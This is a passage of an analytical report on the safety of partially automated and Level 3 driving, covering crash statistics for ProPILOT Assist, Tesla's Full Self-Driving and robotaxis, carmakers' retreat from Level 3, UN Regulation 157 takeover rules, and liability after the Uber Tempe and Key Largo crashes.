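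Differences in where people drove could also hide some of the system's benefit, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If owners of ProPILOT Assist did a larger share of their driving on limited-access roads than other owners did, they would have fewer crashes on slow roads simply because they drove there less, and a real benefit on limited-access roads would look smaller than it was. This probably doesn't fully explain the 43 percent gap in rear-end crashes on slow roads. If other owners drove 26 percent of their miles on limited-access roads, ProPILOT owners would have to drive about 58 percent of theirs there to account for the gap.

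The slow roads can also serve as a rough control for differences between owners. Dividing 0.74 by 0.57 gives 1.30, so cars with ProPILOT Assist had about 30 percent more rear-end crashes on limited-access roads than would be expected from their record on slow roads. The interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.0, which is consistent with anything from a modest benefit to a doubling of the risk.

### Cars with the system and drivers who use it

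The data in both studies showed which cars had partial automation but not whether it was on at the time of a crash. Drivers vary widely in how much they use it. In a trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist cited by Cicchino, drivers used the system for an average of 8 to 20 percent of their miles on limited-access roads, depending on the version, but individual use ranged from 0.2 to 65 percent. Among owners of cars with Super Cruise, 28 percent never used it, and nearly half of the rest used it for less than a tenth of the distance they drove on roads where it was available.

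Low use makes even large effects hard to detect. Suppose BMW owners used the system for 15 percent of their motorway miles. If it halved their crash risk while it was on, their overall crash rate on those roads would fall by 7.5 percent, and if it doubled the risk, the rate would rise by 15 percent. Both figures lie inside the interval that Cicchino found for BMW's lane departures, so her results are consistent with either effect.

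Cicchino's conclusion that there is no convincing evidence of a benefit is sound. The president of IIHS went further by comparing partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", which implies that it neither improves nor worsens safety. The cars were early designs, from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better or lead drivers to supervise less.

Other research has not found a clear reduction in crashes either. Cicchino describes a 2022 study by Leslie and others that compared GM vehicles with and without Super Cruise on limited-access highways and found no meaningful difference in crash risk. The most favorable result is from 2023, when LeBlanc and others found that Cadillac drivers were less likely to brake hard with Super Cruise on than when driving manually or with cruise control alone, in similar conditions. This study did record when the system was on. Smoother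 driving probably prevents some dangerous situations, but hard braking is an awkward measure of supervision because a driver who never notices a stopped car doesn't brake hard either, as the two Ford crashes showed.

### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla knows when its automation is on and how far its cars travel, so it could provide much better evidence than insurers can. Its finance chief claimed in July 2025 that a car using Full Self-Driving was ten times safer than one driven by a human, and its chair repeated the claim that November. Researchers have found several problems with the comparison, most of which bias it in Tesla's favor.

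The largest known error in Tesla's safety comparison is that it used two different definitions of a crash. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* summarizes a May 2026 Reuters investigation, which found that Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many crashes that require towing don't set off an airbag, so human drivers appeared to crash more often. When Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan, used airbag crashes for both groups, Tesla's advantage fell from a factor of ten to about three.

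Some of the remaining advantage must come from the cars. Teslas in the comparison averaged 4.1 years old, against 12.8 years for all US vehicles, and newer cars of any make are more likely to have emergency braking. The drivers also differ, since the national average includes teenagers in old cars. This is one reason Cicchino adjusted for driver age.

In its earlier Autopilot figures, Tesla compared the crash rates of its cars with Autopilot on and with only their active safety features on. Cicchino reports that after Noah Goodall adjusted these figures for the amount of freeway driving, the two rates were closer than Tesla had reported. This comparison is better than one with the national fleet because both groups were driving Teslas.

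Full Self-Driving also works in cities, so the bias from highway driving should be smaller than it was for Autopilot. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates from the company's reports that the share of miles driven off the highway rose from 36 to 42 percent in about a year. If the other 58 percent were as safe as interstate miles, ordinary drivers with the same mix of roads would have about 27 percent fewer crashes than the national average. Adjusting for this would reduce a threefold safety advantage to about 2.2-fold. The estimate is rough because it uses police-reported crashes of all kinds, and airbag crashes may be distributed differently across road types. The shift away from highways also complicates comparisons over time, because more city driving could raise Tesla's crash rate even if the software and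 its supervisors were no worse.

Tesla may also undercount crashes involving Full Self-Driving. Senators Markey and Blumenthal point out in a letter to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026) that Tesla attributes a crash to the software only if it was on at impact or within the previous five seconds. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. Drivers can take much longer than five seconds to steady their steering after taking over, so Tesla's window may leave out crashes that follow a poor handover, though the 30-second window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the automation. Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, which the senators say has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes.

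No published figure adjusts for all of these at once. Full Self-Driving with a supervising driver may still be safer than the same driver alone in the same Tesla, but a factor of ten is not credible, and a factor of three is not an estimate of how much the automation contributes. Even the true figure would measure the software and the driver together. Drivers improve Tesla's record for Full Self-Driving by taking over before a crash, so the record doesn't measure how the software would perform unsupervised.

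### Robotaxis with safety monitors

Unlike privately owned cars, Tesla's early robotaxis in Austin had paid monitors on board. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) counted the crashes Tesla had reported since the service began in June 2025. Fortune (2026) gave an estimate of 800,000 miles driven by mid-January, or about one crash every 57,000 miles.

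Fourteen crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If crashes happen independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000, with 95 percent confidence. The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune put it at about 700,000 miles through November, whereas Jacobs used roughly 500,000 for about the same period in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*.

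Fortune estimated that the robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers of Teslas, who have a minor collision every 229,000 miles, and eight times as often as Americans in general, who crash every 500,000 miles. But the 500,000-mile benchmark counts crashes that drivers reported to the police, while robotaxi companies must report to NHTSA many contacts that nobody would call the police for. Later reports include a Tesla that hit a water-filled pothole in a parking lot at 5 mph and a pickup truck that ran into the back of a stationary Tesla. Jacobs gives a benchmark of one crash per 200,000 miles, which allows for unreported crashes. That would reduce the gap to about 3.5 times, but even this benchmark may leave out bumps like these.

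The reporting rules have also changed. NHTSA describes a revision that added a minimum amount of property damage for reporting less severe crashes of automated vehicles. Counts from before and after the revision aren't strictly comparable, even for the same company.

Comparing injuries would be fairer, because people are more likely to report them in any kind of car. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that two of the 14 crashes caused minor injuries. Two injury crashes in 800,000 miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 110,000 miles to one per 3.3 million miles, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison.

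The monitors presumably lowered the crash rate. Electrek (2026) argues that they were preventing further crashes, which would mean that the software alone would crash more often than the record suggests. If the monitors prevented half of the crashes that would otherwise have happened, the software alone would have crashed about every 29,000 miles, or about every 5,700 miles if they prevented 90 percent. Nobody outside Tesla knows which estimate is closer.

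Human intervention also caused two of the first 14 or so crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes both, in which a remote operator took over from the software while a monitor was on board. In July 2025, after the monitor asked for help, the remote operator drove over a curb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. In both cases, it would have been safer for the car to stay put.

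### After the monitors left

Tesla began running robotaxis without monitors in January 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. According to Motorhead, 19 of the 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file through September happened with monitors and 24 without.

| Service in Austin | Crashes | Estimated miles | Miles per crash (95 percent range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | 14 | 800,000 | 57,000 (34,000 to 105,000) |
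| Without monitors, to September 2026 | 24 | Nearly 2 million | About 83,000 (56,000 to 130,000) |

The crash rate did not obviously rise after Tesla removed the monitors, and it may have fallen. This is poor evidence that the monitors had been useless, because Tesla had improved its software in the meantime and presumably removed them first where it expected the least trouble. According to Electrek, Tesla had only about 20 unsupervised cars in Austin in May, and they kept to a limited, carefully mapped zone.

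UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* reports that the crashes in NHTSA's file had a median pre-crash speed of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph. These speeds are reassuring about severity so far, but we can't infer much from them about how the cars would perform on a motorway, since none of the crashes happened on one.

The two sides also disagree about basic facts. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* says that Tesla claimed more than 3.11 million driverless miles without an injury between January and mid-October. Motorhead counts nearly 2 million miles through September and one driverless crash that put someone in the hospital. Two weeks of driving in October could hardly account for the difference of more than a million miles. Using Tesla's mileage, the crash rate would be about one per 130,000 miles, although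 this divides crashes through September by miles through mid-October.

Where a crash appears in the federal data depends on who is supervising. Tesla also tests Cybercabs with steering wheels and human drivers outside Austin's driverless service, and AutoGuide notes that crashes in these cars go into a separate file for Level 2 systems. In September that file included a 53 mph highway collision in Philadelphia and both Cybercab crashes with reported injuries, none of which appear in the robotaxi file.

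Waymo's passenger service runs without a human driver on board, so its crash record doesn't mix the software's performance with a supervisor's. The company's researchers have compared tens of millions of these miles with human driving, matching crashes by city and severity, and they report considerably fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. These results come from the company itself, and the choice of benchmark is still debatable. But they are far more informative than Tesla's early Austin record, because they cover much more driving and no onboard monitor was there to prevent crashes.

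Waymo's cars also fail. CBS News reports that in 2025 the company recalled more than 1,200 of them because faulty software had led them to hit gates and chains. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting a child who had run out from behind a parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's record comes from cars in which nobody on board has to notice errors, so it is not evidence that a Level 2 car is safe with an inattentive driver.

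### The data that would settle the question

The federal reports alone cannot provide a crash rate. According to Senator Markey's office, NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel. The agency regards the reporting order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to rank companies. The senators want NHTSA to collect mileage, road type, driving conditions and crash severity, and to include incidents short of a crash, such as blocking an ambulance. They also object that Tesla routinely withholds details of Full Self-Driving crashes as confidential.

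Logs of when the automation was on would help most. Suppose a system prevents a fifth of crashes while it is running. With equal mileage on and off the system on comparable roads, researchers would need about 640 crashes in total for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Without logs, they would have to compare all driving in equipped and unequipped cars. If drivers used the system for 15 percent of their miles, the difference would shrink to 3 percent, and they would need about 34,000 crashes. Cicchino's comparison of lane-departure crashes in Nissans on limited-access roads included 69 crashes among cars with ProPILOT Assist and 204 among cars with only lane-departure prevention.

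Logs wouldn't remove the differences between people who use automation and people who don't. A carmaker could address them by enabling lane centering at first in a randomly chosen half of its new cars, which software updates would make fairly easy, and comparing the two halves' crashes per mile on roads where the system works. But low use would again dilute the measured effect.

Even a perfectly measured crash rate would not separate the car's error rate from the driver's detection rate, and the earlier calculation of missed faults uses both. To estimate them, researchers would need a record of each intervention, with enough sensor data to simulate what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. Many interventions would turn out to have been unnecessary, and some would have made things worse, as when the remote operator drove into the fence.

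## Why carmakers dropped or delayed Level 3

Several companies have dropped or postponed Level 3, in which the driver may look away but must take over on request. Their decisions might provide evidence about human supervisors that public crash data doesn't, because the companies have watched people use automation in private tests. In the 2010s Google, Ford and Volvo said the problem was the human driver. From 2020 Audi, Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and BMW mainly blamed cost, weak demand and the law. These explanations overlap, because a car that must give its driver ten seconds to take over is more expensive to build.

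### Google's trial with its own employees

Google first planned a system that would drive on motorways and call on the driver in tricky situations, which looked like a quick way to get a product on sale. In autumn 2012 it lent Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). The volunteers merged onto the motorway and settled into a lane themselves, then switched on the automation. They had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that cameras were filming them.

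The test users told Google that their commutes had become less tiring, but one of them turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) describes videos of people napping, putting on makeup and using their phones at up to 56 mph. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the company gave up on handovers a couple of days after the napping incident. DSHR's Blog (2026) relays a more extreme account from two former Google engineers, in which employees climbed into the back seat or out of a window while the car was moving.

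The accounts differ in their details. Waymo's 2015 post does not mention anyone sleeping, and Krafcik, who dated the filmed tests to 2013, did not join the company until 2015. *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, published by Jalopnik, reports that the trial lasted only a few weeks and that Google had warned the volunteers it would take the car away from anyone who broke the rules.

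People stopped watching within weeks despite a written promise, a camera and a penalty. This agrees with what investigators later found at Uber. But the public accounts don't give the number of volunteers or how much of the time they were inattentive, and most of the memorable clips could have come from one or two people.

The volunteers were also required to watch the road throughout, as Level 2 drivers are. Level 3 rules would have allowed the phones and the makeup, but not the sleeping. Krafcik argued that people who look away find it hard to take over because they "have lost contextual awareness", but none of these accounts describes a test of how the volunteers responded to an alert. In its post, Waymo relied on outside research for evidence of how people respond to alerts, including a government study in which some people took up to 17 seconds to respond and take control. At 65 mph,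 a car travels nearly 500 metres in that time.

### Ford and Volvo

In August 2016, Ford announced that it would go straight to Level 4 instead of adding automation step by step as it had once planned, WardsAuto reported at the time. It intended to have a driverless car for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. Raj Nair, its chief technical officer, gave the reason in MacRumors' *Ford Announces Plans For Fully Autonomous Self-Driving Car By 2021* (2016): "We don't yet know how to manage hand over back to the driver".

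Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Ford's engineers were dozing off during test drives (republished in Carrier Management, 2017). Ford had reportedly tried buzzers, warning lights and vibrating seats, and had put a second engineer in the car to watch the first. Uber removed its second operator later that year.

Ford denied that any engineer had fallen asleep. *Ford Denies Report That Engineers Are Dozing In Self-Driving Test Cars* (Brzozowski, 2017) notes that the denial did not address the alarms. The denial is consistent with Bloomberg's direct quotes from Nair, who said only that engineers came to trust the car and felt no need to pay attention. Ford did not retract its reason for skipping Level 3. Its statement, quoted in *Ford engineers falling asleep at the wheel* (ITS International, 2017), said that such automation could create "a false sense of security" and make it hard for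 the driver to regain awareness and control.

Volvo took the same position. According to Volvo Cars, its chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, called Level 3 "unsafe" at a European Commission conference and said the company would skip it. In *Statement of Volvo Car Corporation*, Karrberg (2017) told a US congressional subcommittee that a car should not depend on getting the driver "back in the loop".

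Samuelsson also told Bloomberg that, according to research, a person doing something else needs two minutes or more to take over. That is far longer than the experiments suggest. The highest average in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues was about 20 seconds, and Merat's drivers steadied their steering within about 40 seconds. His claim that no sensor could see far enough ahead to give the driver enough time was more defensible.

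Other companies thought they could solve the problem by giving drivers more notice. Audi planned to give ten seconds, while Honda and Nissan were developing systems that would give 30. Amnon Shashua, whose company Mobileye supplied several carmakers, said that 30 seconds was enough even to wake a sleeping driver.

### What happened to the Level 3 systems

Carmakers that did develop Level 3 confined it mostly to slow traffic. In April 2026, S&P Global put the price of the German systems at €6,000 to €7,000.

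| System | Top speed | Other conditions | Price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi Traffic Jam Pilot | 60 km/h | Congested motorways with separated directions | Never on sale | Announced in 2017; Audi abandoned it for that generation of the A8 in 2020 |
| Stellantis AutoDrive | 60 km/h | Designed to work at night and in bad weather | Never on sale | Unveiled in February 2025; not launched, but not officially cancelled |
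| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, Germany | 95 km/h | Motorways | €6,000 to €7,000 | Paused in 2026 |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot, United States | 40 mph (64 km/h) | Some highways in California and Nevada, in daylight and good weather | $2,500 a year | Paused in 2026 |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h | Motorways | €6,000 | On sale from 2024; discontinued with the 2026 update of the 7 Series |

Audi built its A8 to accept Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system, once governments allowed it, but dropped the plan in 2020. In Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020), the company's development chief said that no country yet had a procedure for approving such a system and that the A8 was too far through its model life to wait. People close to Audi said that its lawyers also worried about liability if owners neglected to service their cars. A company statement in Autovista24's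 *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020) also cited development costs and expected demand. These reasons had little to do with the human driver, although Audi had mentioned "customer training" when it dropped its American plans in 2018, according to Jalopnik's *Audi Bails On 'Traffic Jam Pilot' Driver Assist For Us Americans*.

In February 2025 Stellantis (2025) described AutoDrive as "ready for deployment". Six months later, three people familiar with the program told Reuters that the company had shelved it because of high costs, technical problems and doubts about demand (BNN Bloomberg, *Stellantis shelves Level 3 driver-assistance program as it downscales software ambitions*, 2025). Stellantis confirmed only that it had not launched the system. It cited limited demand and said the technology was still available.

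Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class in January 2026. In *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Dnistran calls this a pause despite the headline, and quotes a spokesman who said the system offered customers little benefit and a better one would follow in two or three years. According to WardsAuto, the company also cited the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state in the US, and is now developing a version for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h).

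BMW's system is the clearest case of a product withdrawn from sale (electrive, *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving*). But BMW's research chief said in March 2026 that the company would return to Level 3 if it could do so profitably.

Few people paid, which is unsurprising given the price per hour of use. An owner who spent ten minutes in suitable traffic on each of 220 working days a year, and kept the car for four years, would have about 147 hours to read or watch films. At a price of €6,000, that is €41 an hour. An American subscriber with the same commute would have paid about $68 an hour.

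### How slow takeovers raise the cost

If the steering motor fails in a Level 2 car, the driver should already be watching and can turn the wheel, but a Level 3 car has to handle the failure itself until the driver is ready to take over.

The car therefore has to detect obstacles a long way ahead. To give the driver ten seconds' notice of a stationary obstacle and then room to brake at 7 metres per second squared, it must detect the obstacle about 187 metres away at 60 km/h, 314 metres away at 95 km/h and 454 metres away at 130 km/h. It needs much less distance if it does the braking itself, since stopping takes only about 20 metres at 60 km/h and 93 metres at 130 km/h. But its sensors and software must then be good enough to handle, without help, whatever appears during the handover. BMW's system used lidar, an expensive sensor that measures distance with laser light.

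A Level 3 car also needs backups for its essential systems. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that turning its newest Level 2 system into a Level 3 one would mainly require fully redundant steering, braking and power. If a car's only steering system failed at 60 km/h, the car could travel 167 metres before a driver given ten seconds' notice had to respond. Audi also duplicated some of the computing, sending control signals from both a central controller and a separate unit in the radar, according to Just Auto.

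If the driver never responds, the car has to stop safely. Audi's would have stopped in its lane, which is tolerable in a traffic jam but dangerous on a fast-moving motorway. Pulling over is safer, but requires a car that can change lanes without help.

A low speed limit makes all of this easier, but the driver has to take over more often. Audi's system would have handed back control whenever the car passed 60 km/h or the queue broke up, according to Computer & Automation's *Audi AI traffic jam pilot*. Shashua thought a takeover request every ten minutes would annoy people even if they had 30 seconds to respond.

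A Level 4 car needs the same backups and more, so removing the human does not save money on them. Level 3 is hard to sell because the owner pays for much of a driverless car's equipment but still has to stay awake and ready to drive.

### A return to constant supervision

The German carmakers replaced Level 3 with more capable Level 2 systems. According to electrive, BMW's Motorway Assistant lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h and confirm lane changes with a glance. The package that includes it costs €1,450 in the iX3 and was expected to cost about the same in the updated 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz's replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, also drives on city streets, but Dnistran notes that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. S&P Global expects advanced Level 2 to grow much faster than Level 3 until 2030.

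These systems cost less partly because they rely on the driver instead of a backup system. The driver again has to notice silent failures, while travelling at more than twice the speed at which BMW allowed drivers to look away. Google had concluded from its trial that people could not be relied on to do this.

Dropping or delaying Level 3 may reduce safety only slightly at first. Level 3 worked only in limited conditions, so owners already had to drive or supervise the rest of the time, and Stellantis had planned to offer Level 2 above 60 km/h in the same package. Owners mainly lose a system that tells them when to take over in slow traffic, where mistakes do less harm. The spread of Level 2 to city streets probably matters more, because people have to supervise the car for much more of their driving.

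### Companies still pursuing Level 3

Honda released its first Level 3 car in 2021. The company leased just 100 of them in Japan, and the system worked only in motorway congestion.

S&P Global (2025) reported that BYD had a license to test Level 3 in China and hoped to offer it through software updates that year. But TechInsights' *China, the Remaining Major Market for Level 3* (2026) found only tightly regulated trials there in April 2026. BAIC's Arcfox brand and Changan were testing cars on public roads at low speed in a single lane. TechInsights describes these trials as preparation for Level 4, not as commercial launches.

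Among American carmakers, General Motors said in October 2025 that it would introduce eyes-off driving in 2028, and Ford announced the same target year in January 2026. Sensors and computers are getting cheaper, and UN rules now allow Level 3 at up to 130 km/h, although S&P Global notes that few countries have adopted the higher limit in national law. A system that worked at normal motorway speeds would be worth more to buyers and would interrupt them less often, but it would need to detect hazards much farther ahead.

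### Business decisions as evidence about people

None of the four companies that retreated from 2020 onwards said that customers had failed to take over. This is weak evidence that customers can take over, because Audi and Stellantis never let customers use their systems, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW sold theirs for narrow conditions in which takeovers should be relatively easy. A company would also have little reason to publicize such failures. Takeover records from the Mercedes-Benz and BMW cars would be much more informative than the companies' decisions to stop selling the systems.

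Google, Ford and Volvo, which made the earlier statements about human limits, were all promoting Level 4, so they stood to gain from calling a rival's halfway product unsafe. Google had other motives too, including, according to Waymo's post, helping people who cannot drive. But its stated concern is more credible because it gave up a quick route to market and later ran cars with no driver. Ford and Volvo missed their 2021 target for Level 4 and sold Level 2 systems that depend on the driver's constant attention.

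Ford's changes of plan are especially hard to explain by what it knew about drivers. Three months after its statement about a false sense of security, it replaced its chief executive, and by August 2017 the new one was reviewing the driverless program, according to Fortune (2017). Ford later put BlueCruise in more than a million cars and then returned to Level 3. People cannot have become much better at regaining awareness in those nine years. Better sensors may give drivers more notice, but Ford has not shown that they will use the extra time well.

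## Legal duties and liability when the car hands back control

A Level 3 user who is reading when the car asks for help has broken no rule. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how long the user gets to respond, what the car must do in the meantime, and who is legally responsible for a crash if the handover goes badly. The technical rules are fairly precise and require less of people than the simulator experiments might suggest. Liability is less settled, and the best-known court cases involve people whose job was to watch the road throughout.

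### A takeover under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and UN treaty records list 57 parties. It now allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, but a car that goes faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place.

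For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue a transition demand early enough to wait for an unresponsive driver and still stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking at 4 metres per second squared takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres. For an unexpected event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. It must also do so immediately if a fault stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

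The request begins as a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and any film or game on the car's own screen stops. Within four seconds the warning has to become stronger and, if the car is moving, include a vibration. The car keeps driving throughout. If the driver does not take over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which is a gentle stop with the hazard lights on. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing this, but it may begin immediately after a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane-keeping system.

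The car may not use a takeover request to make the driver deal with an imminent collision. If avoiding a crash requires braking of at least 5 metres per second squared, the car must brake or swerve, and it may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It must also be able to stop for a stationary vehicle from any operating speed. Uber's test car in Tempe, by contrast, held back emergency braking and relied on the operator.

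The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It issues a takeover request if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two kinds of sign, such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, in the past 30 seconds. These checks should detect a sleeping driver, but a driver watching a film can easily pass them. The table shows what could happen if a driver fell asleep at 130 km/h and the car took the full time allowed for each check, then began to stop ten seconds after the request.

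| Seconds after the driver falls asleep | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 30 | Judges the driver unavailable and gives a warning |
| 45 | Issues a transition demand |
| 49 | Makes the demand stronger |
| 55 | Begins to stop |
| 64 | Comes to a standstill |

If the car held its speed until it began to stop, it would travel more than 2 kilometres with nobody able to take over. Safety under these rules therefore depends on how well the car can drive itself for about a minute.

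### How ten seconds compares with measured takeover times

Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, so the typical driver would act before the warning has to become stronger. Under the invented distribution used earlier for the slowest drivers, about 200 in 1,000 would still not have acted after four seconds, and about 3 in 1,000 after ten.

Those three would not necessarily crash. Under Regulation 157, the car usually starts to stop when the time budget runs out, whereas in most simulator experiments it reached an obstacle. The slowest participant in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment, who took 25.7 seconds, would have found the car already stopped. That is much better than a collision, but a car stopped in a live lane is still a hazard.

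The regulation does less about the period just after a takeover, when drivers in Merat's study needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering. If a driver responds to a takeover request by taking hold of the wheel, the car gives up control only once it has confirmed that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. This should prevent some handovers to drivers who aren't looking, but the Volvo test-track experiments showed that a driver can look at a scene without understanding it.

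The car is also not allowed to switch automatically to ordinary lane centering after a handover. This makes the driver less likely to be confused about who is steering, but it removes steering support at a difficult moment. Emergency braking stays on, and the car is allowed to reduce its steering corrections gradually.

A silent failure triggers none of these steps. The regulation requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand back control, but a car can fail to do so. National law has to determine who is legally responsible for what happens next.

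### What national laws ask of the user

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn away from the road while an approved system drives. They must stay ready to notice a takeover request and take over without undue delay when one comes. They must also take over, even without a request, if obvious circumstances show that the system can no longer be used as intended. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver. Victims can claim from the vehicle's keeper without proving fault, while the driver can avoid liability by showing that they were not at fault.

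Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls the person in the seat the "user-in-charge" and protects them from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. A company that vouches for the system answers to the regulator instead. The user must still be fit to drive and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity ends when the user takes control, or when the time allowed for responding to a transition demand (the car's signal to take over) runs out.

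Suppose a user takes eight seconds to put away a laptop, and the car commits a traffic offence in the meantime. If the British response period were ten seconds, the user would still be immune. A German court might have to decide whether eight seconds was an undue delay, because the ten-second rule in Regulation 157 limits when the car may begin to stop and does not give the driver a legal grace period.

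The British government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In May 2026 the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* still described an older system, under which the government lists the vehicles that count as self-driving. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer of a listed vehicle must compensate victims first and can then claim the money back from the manufacturer, so victims don't have to prove which piece of software failed.

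The United States has no national approval for Level 3. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and states decide what may run on their roads. Nevada accepted Mercedes-Benz's own certification of Drive Pilot in January 2023, and California issued a permit that June. States also differ on who counts as the operator. California's vehicle code defines the operator as the person in the driver's seat, while Florida law treats the automated driving system as the operator whenever it is engaged. Someone who crosses a state line without touching the controls could therefore go from operator to passenger under traffic law.

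In December 2025 China's industry ministry gave its first conditional permits for Level 3 cars to one Changan model and one Arcfox model. The Changan could drive itself at up to 50 km/h on set roads in Chongqing, and the Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Selected companies ran the cars, so the permits did not let ordinary buyers look away from the road. Under local rules in Shenzhen, in force since 2022, the driver must compensate victims when a car with a driver is at fault. The driver can then claim from the manufacturer if a defect was responsible. The driver may therefore have to pay first and then prove a software defect, a burden that the British insurance rule is meant to remove.

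### The UN's newer regulation

A broader set of UN rules would cover automated driving, including on ordinary streets. They include Level 3 systems that return control to a driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the software supplier AUTOCRYPT, says the rules distinguish features that need a person to take over from features that do not. A car with a feature that needs a person must check that the person is ready before it transfers control, and must stop safely if nobody responds.

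The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on June 24, 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) said they were expected to take effect about a month later. But the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object to the regulation, so it is not yet in force and is unlikely to take effect before the end of January 2027. It will fail if more than a fifth of the parties object.

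The United States is not bound by that regulation. It takes part in a parallel agreement under which each country puts the rules through its own national process and can decline to adopt them (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

One dispute during the drafting was over whether the car should meet a lower standard when a human is available. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting draft guidance that had set a lower standard for the final stop when there was a fallback user, so that features with and without a fallback user would both aim for a safe and lawful stopping place. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the international federation of motoring organizations (FIA), argues that responsibility should not shift to the user while the system is driving. The UN rules govern vehicle approval,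 so countries will still have to settle that question in their own traffic and liability laws.

### The prosecutions after Tempe

In March 2019 the prosecutor for Yavapai County, Arizona, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for Elaine Herzberg's death. The office had taken over the case because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where the crash happened, had worked with Uber on a safety campaign. In a short letter, the Yavapai prosecutor gave little explanation for the finding but recommended more expert analysis of what the person behind the wheel could have seen. The case then went back to Maricopa County.

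Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, two and a half years after the crash. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). The conviction could become a misdemeanor if she completed her probation.

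Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury decided what she had been looking at or whether an attentive operator would have stopped in time. According to Fox News, her lawyers claimed that while a television program played, she was looking at a messaging app Uber employees used for work. If that was true, her distraction came partly from the job, but Uber's rules still required her to watch the road.

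*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it was reasonable to expect Vasquez, or anyone, to respond instantly. It classes the car as Level 3, which makes the charge look harsher than it was, because Uber employed her to watch the road throughout. The better question is whether a person can do that job alone for a whole shift, and evidence from Uber's own operators suggests that many could not.

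Uber quickly reached a settlement with Herzberg's family, so the company bore some responsibility in civil law. Criminal law is harder to apply to a company like Uber, where different engineers and managers made the decisions that weakened the safeguards. A prosecutor might not be able to prove that any one of them, or the company as a whole, was criminally negligent. It is much easier to prosecute one person when the evidence includes a phone and a video.

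### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. McGee was responsible for driving the whole time, and the United Nations rules for Level 2 systems also place that responsibility on the driver.

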